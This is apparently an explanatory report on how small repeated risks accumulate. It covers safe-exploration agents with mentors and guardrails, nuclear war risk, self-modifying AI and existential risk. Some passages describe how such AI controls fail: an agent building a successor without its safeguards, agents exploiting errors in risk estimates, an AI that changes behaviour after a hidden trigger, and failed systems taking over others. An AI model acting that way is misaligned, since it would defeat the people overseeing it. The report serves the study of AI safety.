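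The agent has two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 1/2. The uncertain one either gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to "forever" and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i = 0, 1, 2, …, which add up to the other 1/2. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9.

At step 0, the uncertain action has a 1/4 chance of paying already. If it pays, the agent can repeat it for ever, which has a value of 1. If it doesn't, the agent has lost one step's reward and can return to the safe action, which gives a value of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The value of trying once is therefore

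0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

which is better than the 0.5 from never trying.

Suppose the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that this action will ever pay is now only 1/103. Even if we generously give all those cases a value of 1, another try has a value of at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 = 0.455

This is below 0.5, so the agent never tries again. By the same calculation, any failed try from step 9 onwards ends exploration permanently.

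If an action would only start to yield reward at step 1,000, an agent that stopped exploring earlier never finds out. Stopping doesn't guarantee that the agent is safe, either. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that AIXI's initial probabilities determine whether it avoids traps or heads straight into them.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. It usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, but sometimes it lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices.

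Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor provably tends to zero, and its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The proofs assume that Mentee gives some initial probability to the real environment and to the mentor's actual way of choosing, and that its planning horizon doesn't keep lengthening.

In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one lost 30 points at every later step. An agent called Mentee could defer to a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random, and it did so on about 7% of its steps. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

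These theorems don't bound the risk of harm, either per action or in total. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself while exploiting if it wrongly expects a good result from a fatal action.

### Pessimism about anything new

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a limit on the total risk. Their agent has a set of world-models, which are hypotheses about how the environment responds to actions. It keeps just enough of the most probable ones to cover a share β of the total probability, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across these models. It asks a mentor to act when the mentor might do much better, or when every policy has a worst case of no reward.

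For any event that has never happened, one possible world-model makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Observations made before the event can't distinguish the two models. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps the pessimistic model in its set and assigns a worst-case value of zero to any action that would cause the event. It chooses another action or calls the mentor.

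The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial probability of the gloomy model. If w is one in a million, keeping this limit to 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. The limit covers the agent's whole lifetime and does not grow with the number of actions. The guarantee can fail only if misleading evidence makes the true model look very improbable, and a fair-game argument like the one used for Lévy's result limits the chance that this ever happens.

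The designers don't have to describe the event, but a program must be able to recognise it within a set limit on computing time. The agent's models must also include the real environment. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical way to calculate the agent's choices in a complex environment.

Ebtekar and Cohen obtain a similar result with a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial probabilities allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it can tell, a great deal to lose. The "golden handcuffs" in the paper's title refer to this situation. Whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

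The required size of L depends on how complicated the event is. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event, the reward-maximizing part of the agent never causes the event unless a mentor has caused it first. This holds with certainty at every step of an endless run. But each extra bit in the program doubles the required L, and the theorem doesn't give the value of C.

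A larger L also protects against repeats. If L is 1,024 times the minimum, then by Ebtekar and Cohen's formula the reward-maximizing part cannot be the cause of any of the first 37 occurrences. As the event recurs, it stops being novel and the protection eventually runs out.

The agent can't be computed exactly, so any real system would have to approximate it. It avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and it can't reach outcomes that require better performance than any mentor can manage.

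### Checking each action in advance

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action before the agent takes it. Several theories about the world may fit the data but predict different risks for the same action. The guardrail uses the highest risk that any sufficiently plausible theory predicts, and blocks the action if this exceeds a threshold.

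A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, the guardrail has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never underestimating the risk of any action at any step. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a δ of 5%, α has to be below about one in 20,000. With a smaller α, more theories count as plausible, so the guardrail blocks more actions, including harmless ones.

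The guarantee covers all steps at once, but it limits only the risk of each action. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of harm, would have about a 93% chance of causing harm. They tested guardrails on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a payout was too high. Even with a guardrail that used the true risk of every arm, many runs ended in an explosion when the threshold was 10%.

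To limit the total risk, the operator could lower the threshold over time, as in the earlier budget for releases. With a threshold of 1%/(t(t + 1)) at step t, the chance that harm ever occurs is at most 1% plus δ. But the millionth action could carry a risk of at most one in 100 trillion. If every available action has some small fixed risk, the guardrail will eventually block them all.

The guarantee also assumes exact probabilities, but a practical guardrail would probably estimate them with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues list preventing the agent from learning to exploit errors in these estimates as an open problem. Such errors could leave some hazard at any threshold.

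### When the mentor makes mistakes

The lifetime guarantees for the two pessimistic agents do not cover harm caused by the mentor. Suppose the mentor has a fixed probability q of causing a terminal harm each time it takes over. The hazard from the mentor at each step is then q times the probability that the agent calls the mentor, so the total hazard is finite only if the expected number of calls is finite.

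For Mentee, nobody has shown that the number of calls to the mentor is finite. For single-step calls, Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the squared calling probabilities is finite. But a calling probability of 1/t at step t would also meet this condition, and it would lead to endless calls. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent's probability of calling the mentor tends to zero, but not how fast.

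Ebtekar and Cohen's agent calls a mentor whenever its expected value is too low, and the expected number of these calls is finite. But it also starts calls at random, with probability 1/t^(1/3) at step t, to learn what its mentors can do. This probability falls much more slowly than 1/t, so the random calls never stop, and a mentor with a fixed error rate is certain to cause the harm in an endless run. If each random call lasted one step and carried a one-in-a-million risk, the expected number of harms would reach 1 after about 540 million steps, compared with one million steps if the mentor made every decision.

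The real calls last longer. If each reward counts 0.99 times as much as one a step earlier, the agent's mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth. Starting random calls with probability 1/t² at step t would make their number finite, but the agent might then never learn what its best mentor could have shown it.

If the harm is repairable, a mentor's mistake also sets a precedent for the event. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee then no longer covers it, and Ebtekar and Cohen's covers further occurrences only if L is larger than the minimum.

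A mentor's error rate can also depend on what the agent has already done. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, heads gives more reward, and an observer checks whether the choices favour heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become 99% certain of a bias. But the agent learns to prefer heads, so the observer almost surely becomes that certain, whatever the value of β. If β is close enough to 1, the agent is very unlikely to make the choice that takes the observer past 99%, so the mentor almost certainly makes it, by tossing the coin as usual.

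So a mentor that is safe when it acts alone may complete a harm that the agent's earlier actions set up. Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers need to study whether mentors can stay safe when they take over situations that others created. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who then took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

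## The argument applied to nuclear war, self-modifying AI and human survival

The idea that a small repeated risk must end in disaster entered public debate through nuclear weapons, decades before anyone applied it to AI.

### Nuclear war as a matter of time

In December 1960, the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow gave a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, later printed as *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He argued that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would go off through accident, folly or madness. He called it a certainty that, without an agreement to restrict these weapons, China and several other states would have the bomb within six years and some bombs would go off within ten.

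China tested its first bomb in 1964, but no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Snow did not state a yearly risk, but a 95% chance of use within ten years corresponds to about 26% a year. At that rate, the chance of no use from 1961 to 2026 would be about one in 290 million, so the risk must have been far lower than he thought or have fallen soon afterwards. But his prediction applied only if there was no agreement on nuclear tests, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all tests except those underground. The lack of nuclear use in the decade after his prediction is therefore evidence against his ten-year limit only to the extent that the treaty made no difference. It is not evidence against the weaker claim that use is certain eventually, because no finite record could be.

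Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, defended that weaker claim. If the yearly risk of nuclear war stays constant, war is only a matter of time, and the way to survive is to change the conditions that produce the risk. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), he estimated the risk from one route, a crisis like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. He multiplied four numbers:

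- the yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis, which he put at three in 50 years
- the chance that such an event grows into a crisis, one in three
- the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, 10% to 50%
- the chance that this use grows into a full-scale war, again 10% to 50%

The product is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. At the upper figure, the chance of full-scale war passes 50% after 138 years, and at the lower one after about 3,500 years. Either risk makes war certain over unlimited time, but the higher one is more urgent. The historical record hardly helps to tell which is right, because the chance of getting through 81 years without full-scale war is 67% at a yearly risk of 0.5% and 98% at 0.02%. The last two numbers in the product are little more than informed opinion, since the Cuban missile crisis is the only event of its kind.

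In *The Probability of Nuclear War* (1989), Avenhaus, Brams and colleagues showed that if the yearly risk of nuclear war falls fast enough, instead of staying constant, the chance of never having one stays above zero. The following table illustrates this with a risk that starts at 1% a year.

| Yearly risk | Chance of war within 100 years | Chance of war in an endless run |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63.4% | 100% |
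| Halves every 50 years | 42.1% | 51.7% |
| Halves every 50 years until it reaches 0.01%, then stays there | 42.1% | 100% |
| Halves every 10 years | 13.9% | 13.9% |

Hellman's conclusion follows if the risk in each period never falls below some fixed positive level, and the 1989 result follows if the risks over all periods add up to a finite total. The two results don't contradict each other, but they rest on different assumptions about the world, and which assumption is right depends on politics and weapons.

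The real hazard of nuclear war doesn't fall smoothly. John F. Kennedy is said to have put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. At the lower figure, those two weeks added as much cumulative hazard as 40 years at 1% a year. A lasting peace would therefore require severe crises to become rarer or milder quickly enough for their probabilities of causing war to have a finite sum. Calm decades between crises don't reduce that sum. Abolishing nuclear weapons would lower the hazard a great deal, but people would still know how to build them. It is hard to say whether that knowledge would keep the hazard above some minimum for as long as there are states to use it.

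### A billion self-modifications

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked for years on AI systems that rewrite their own code. Such a system might change itself an enormous number of times, and discussions of MIRI's work often use the example of a billion changes. If each change carries a new risk of corrupting the system's goals, and nothing later can restore them, the chance of permanent corruption grows with every change.

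Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains MIRI's interest in mathematical proof by saying that the total probability of catastrophic failure should have no significant "conditionally independent" part at each self-modification. In this report's terms, the hazard should not have a floor, meaning that success at all earlier steps should not leave the next step as dangerous as the first.

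If the conditionally independent chance of failure per modification is small enough, it does not add up to near certainty over a billion modifications, although people discussing self-modifying AI sometimes say that any such chance does.

| Chance of failure per modification | Chance of at least one failure in a billion |
|---|---|
| 10^−6 | practically 100% |
| 10^−9 | 63.2% |
| 10^−10 | 9.5% |
| 10^−12 | 0.1% |

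Many people would tolerate a risk of 10^−12 per modification over a billion modifications, but it is hard in practice to know that the risk is that low. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take 3 trillion trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the future modifications. Yudkowsky concludes that statistical testing is unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that represents the system's goals.

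Proofs accumulate risk differently. If the axioms are true and the proof is correct, the conclusion is true, so a chain of a billion correct proofs is as reliable as the axioms it starts from. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms misdescribe the system, the chance of failure from this cause is at most 1% whether there is one modification or a billion, because the same error underlies every step.

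The computer that checks the proofs can still make mistakes, but engineers can make them extremely rare. Suppose the code contains a million numbers, and a hardware fault corrupts each with probability 10^−20 during a modification. If any one corrupted number is fatal, the chance of failure over a billion modifications is about one in 100,000. If somebody proves that the code still works with any single number wrong, failure requires two faults in the same modification. If faults are independent, the chance of failure over a billion modifications drops to about 5 in 10^20.

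### The obstacle to trusting a successor

An agent that relies on proofs has difficulty approving its own successor. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, describes this as a problem of trust. An agent *tiles* if it creates agents much like itself, which create others in turn, like identical tiles covering a floor. The original agent needs a reason to believe that all the later agents will keep similar goals.

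The natural reason to trust a successor would be a proof that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out in the simplest case. In a formal system of the usual kind, the statement "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" can be proved only when S can be proved. An agent that uses such a system therefore can't prove in general that a successor's conclusions in the same system will be true. It can prove this for a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation needs a weaker system than the last, and the strength eventually runs out. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

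Yudkowsky's paper with Marcello Herreshoff presents technical ways around the obstacle for agents that reason by logic in settings without chance. It extends these only crudely to agents that reason with probabilities, and it leaves open what criterion such an agent should use to approve changes to itself.

Readers of the post questioned whether this would apply to a real AI. They argued that self-improvement could equally be modeled on a chess program that adjusts how it weighs positions by counting which weights win games, and that nobody could say in advance which model would matter. Yudkowsky grants that the paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compares it to describing a machine that plays perfect chess given unlimited computing power, which is far from a working chess computer but shows an understanding of the game. The comparison supports the research as a starting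 point but doesn't estimate the hazard of any actual system. Today's large language models don't approve changes to themselves by proof.

### Four replies about the hazard

Several objections in the discussions accept the picture of a self-modifying AI but deny that its failures accumulate.

One objection is that failures at different steps would come from a shared design flaw, and a run of successes is evidence against such a flaw. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a flaw that ruins one modification in ten. After ten clean modifications, the chance that the flaw is present drops to 26%. But if the flaw ruins only one modification in a million, ten successes leave the chance at almost exactly 50%, and the chance of failure over a billion modifications is about 50%. This is still terrible, though lower than the near certainty of failure under a known risk of one in a million. The objection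 shifts the question from how often modifications fail to how likely the design is to be flawed.

Another objection is that the chance of failure may shrink with each modification. If the chances are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the union bound puts the total chance of failure at no more than 1.12%. Independent risks can shrink like this because independence doesn't require them to be equal. One reply to the objection confused independence with stationarity by asking how independent chances could drop. A better question is what would make each modification ten times safer than the one before. A system that grows more capable might spend part of its new computing power on more thorough checks. It might instead settle for a risk of 10^−10 per modification because further checks looked wasteful. The total chance of failure would then be 9.5% after a billion modifications and 95% after 30 billion.

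A third reply is that later versions would find and repair the mistakes of earlier ones, as programmers do. This would remove the hazard only if every mistake could be repaired. Suppose one modification in a million introduces an error in the goals, and the system catches 99.9% of these errors before they become permanent. The hazard is then 10^−9 per modification, and a billion modifications still bring a 63.2% chance of permanent failure. A fault in the error-checking code is especially hard to catch, because the system may classify it as correct. A more intelligent system also does not necessarily repair its goals, because it may learn what its designers intended without adopting that as its goal.

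The billion modifications may also never happen. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that self-improvement is substantially less likely than people assume. The standard view is that an AI able to improve itself would do so, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib doubts this because an improved AI could threaten the original in much the way that a very capable AI could threaten humans. If he is right, an AI that takes the argument about a billion modifications seriously has a motive to avoid them. Avoiding them would reduce n in the formula without changing the risk per step. But people can make the modifications instead, and Salib notes that humans might create dangerous superintelligent AI without help from AI systems.

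### A quantity that never falls in expectation

Besides proof, another proposed way to keep the total risk bounded over an endless run is to give the system's condition a score X between 0 and 1, where 0 means that a catastrophe has happened and the score can't recover. The system may modify itself only if, given everything known at the time, the expected score afterwards is at least as high as the current score. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *submartingale*, and it corresponds to a game that is fair or favours the player.

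Under this rule, the chance of never having a catastrophe is at least the starting score.

1. After any number of modifications, the expected score is at least the starting score.
2. The score is never above 1, and it is 0 in every run that has had a catastrophe. The expected score is therefore at most the chance that no catastrophe has happened yet.
3. So that chance is at least the starting score, however many modifications there have been.

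With a starting score of 0.99, the lifetime chance of catastrophe is at most 1%, even if every modification involves some luck.

In practice, the rule works as a risk budget, in which a modification must reduce later risk by enough to offset the risk it adds. Suppose the score is 0.99 and a proposed modification has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The rule permits it only if success would raise the score to at least 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, which means cutting the remaining lifetime risk from 1% to about 0.9%. The modification might do this by giving the system information that lets it avoid a larger risk later.

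Critics replied that this describes the goal but not how to reach it, and they have a point. Any system with some chance of lasting safety has such a score, because that chance, recalculated as the record grows, is one. If a system's hazard never falls below some positive floor, its survival probability tends to zero, so its score can't start above zero. A system therefore has a suitable score exactly when it has some chance of lasting safety, which is what the designers wanted in the first place. The score is still useful for individual decisions because it sets a condition that a risky step must meet before anyone takes it. But it is hard to calculate correctly. If it is based on tests, any new situation can invalidate it, and a system that overrates its own condition will approve steps that use up the budget unnoticed.

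### Is the risk from AI paid once?

A later dispute concerns powerful AI in general. On one view, the danger comes only once. If an AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone and doesn't, people can expect to be safe from it afterwards. On this view, an AI with acceptable goals would protect those goals from change, rather than acquire new ones at random each day, because nearly any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps pursuing it.

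Those who think the risk compounds reply that the AI may upgrade itself or design successors and, like humans, could make mistakes when it does. It may also behave well in every ordinary situation until some trigger, perhaps a problem unlike anything in its training, permanently changes its behavior for the worse. The trigger might not appear for years, so even a risk determined when the AI was created could look to people like a yearly one.

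These views can be combined. Let q be the risk at creation and h the hazard in each later year. The chance of catastrophe within n years is

1 − (1 − q)(1 − h)^n

If q, the risk at creation, is 10% and h is zero, the chance of harm stays at 10% forever. If h is 0.1% a year, the chance rises to 18.6% after a century and 66.9% after a thousand years. Over the next few decades, q dominates, so the dispute matters little to someone concerned with that period. Over the next ten thousand years, the chance of harm depends almost entirely on whether h is exactly zero, or falls quickly enough to have a finite sum.

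Even if every AI system has at least a small chance of going wrong each year, the others could contain any one that fails, provided that failures are uncorrelated and each system controls only a share of the world's resources. Suppose there are nine systems, each with a 1% chance of failure a year, and a catastrophe requires at least five to fail in the same year. If every failed system is replaced before the next year, the chance of catastrophe is about one in 80 million a year, which adds up to only 1.2% over a million years.

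That result depends almost entirely on the assumption that failures are uncorrelated. If 1% of each system's failures come from a cause that makes all nine fail at once, the yearly chance of catastrophe is at least one in 10,000, and the cumulative chance passes 50% within about 6,900 years. A failed system might also take over others or draw them in, as happened among the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

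Some people argue that no arrangement of this kind can work for long. They say that an AI's actions have effects throughout the world, that it can't correct effects it can't detect or predict, and that as the machinery grows, these effects multiply faster than any control process can follow. Their opponents answer that people can reason reliably about a system without simulating it in full, just as an engineer can show that a bridge will hold without tracking each atom. Imperfect control alone doesn't make catastrophe certain. The pessimists would also need to show that some undetected effects carry a risk of human extinction that doesn't fall fast enough over time, and they haven't shown this.

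### Human survival over many centuries

The same question arises for all threats to humanity combined. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, which makes it a terminal harm. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the risk at about one in six over the next hundred years. If that risk stayed the same in every century, humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting a thousand years. Ord therefore argues that humanity must lower the risk and keep lowering it, so that the total over the whole future stays small.

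Our species has lasted about 2,000 centuries, so by the rule of three its risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, is at most about 0.15% per century. Only a species that has survived can examine its own record, and philosophers dispute how far this weakens the inference. The record includes only a few decades of nuclear weapons and even fewer years of advanced AI, so it provides almost no evidence about the risks Ord considers largest.

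David Thorstad, a philosopher, draws an uncomfortable consequence from a persistently high risk in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose every century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk per century is always r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks as they are. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, the value of this century plus the expected value of all later ones. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv. Removing this century's risk completely would be worth v, the value of one century of human life, however high the risk was.

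That may still be an enormous benefit, but it is far below the astronomical values that some people attach to reducing existential risk. Those values require the assumption that the present is an unusually dangerous time that will soon end, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. The next table shows how strongly the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth depends on the length of the dangerous period. The risk is set at 20% per century during that period and 0.01% per century afterwards.

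| Length of the dangerous period | Value of the reduction, in centuries |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 200 |
| 10 centuries | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.104 |
| Endless | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not reach the safe period, so the prospect of that period adds hardly anything. Thorstad examines several reasons to expect a short period of danger, including economic growth, growing wisdom and the settlement of other planets, and finds none of them convincing. For example, if five settlements each had an independent 10% chance of destruction per century, the chance of losing all five in the same century would be only one in 100,000. But having several settlements would help against a danger such as an asteroid, not against a cause that could reach them all.

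His calculation covers only a reduction in risk that lasts one century. Safety work that lowers the risk permanently would be worth more. If the risk is 20% per century, the expected future is four centuries. Halving the risk for this century alone would raise that to four and a half centuries, while halving it permanently would raise it to nine.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, tries to explain why the risk might fall. It uses a hazard rate δ(t) at each moment. The chance of surviving forever is e raised to minus the integral of δ(t) over all future time, which is positive exactly when that integral is finite. This is the continuous-time version of the summable-hazards condition. In the model, technology makes people richer but can also create danger, which society can reduce by giving up some consumption. As people grow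 richer, additional consumption matters less to them and the future is worth more, so they spend more on safety. Under broad conditions, the hazard first rises with technology and then falls.

In this model, if the hazard depends only on the current level of technology, doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level and so halves the cumulative hazard. For example, a century at a risk of 0.5% a year gives a 39% chance of catastrophe, while 50 years at the same rate gives 22%. Faster progress would raise the risk in the near term, because dangerous technology would arrive sooner, but lower the risk that a catastrophe ever happens.

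Whether faster growth raises the total risk depends on where the danger comes from. If each invention carries its own risk when people first try it, going faster packs the same risks into fewer years and the total doesn't change. If safety research takes calendar time, going faster also leaves less time to make each new technology safe, and the total rises. Aschenbrenner and Trammell allow that bad policy, or risks caused directly by acceleration, can offset the benefit of faster growth. So the condition of a finite integral is sound, and Thorstad's doubts are only about whether growth will satisfy it, which depends on how people govern dangerous technology.

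### The hazard of not acting

The comparison so far has been between an action with a small risk and a safe alternative, but often no safe alternative exists. In his speech, Snow admitted that a disarmament agreement carried a risk, and weighed it against what he saw as certain disaster without one. A state that gave up nuclear weapons might face more conventional wars. A society that refuses to build an AI system stays exposed to the diseases and accidents that the system might have prevented.

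In such a case, one has to compare the cumulative risks of both courses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society faces a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe from all present causes. Introducing a new AI system carries a one-time risk of 3%, but would then cut the total yearly risk to 0.07%, including the continuing risk from the system itself.

| Years from now | Chance of catastrophe without the system | Chance of catastrophe with it |
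|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 9.6% |
| 500 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| Endless | 100% | 100% |

The system is more dangerous than the alternative for the first 23 years and safer after that. Over unlimited time, catastrophe is certain with either, because the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. Anyone who rejected the system because its small yearly risk makes catastrophe certain would have to reject the alternative for the same reason.

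The society can also wait. Suppose ten more years of research would lower the one-time risk from 3% to 1%. Over the next hundred years, the chance of catastrophe would then be 8.9%, slightly lower than the 9.6% from acting at once. If the same improvement took 20 years, the chance would be 10.1%, and waiting would be worse. The break-even point is a delay of about 16 years.

These results assume that the society knows the risks. If the one-time risk were 10% instead of 3%, and waiting still lowered it to 1%, a delay of up to about 73 years would be worthwhile. A society with a long record of the present dangers and none of the new one knows the figures in the first column of the table much better than those in the second.
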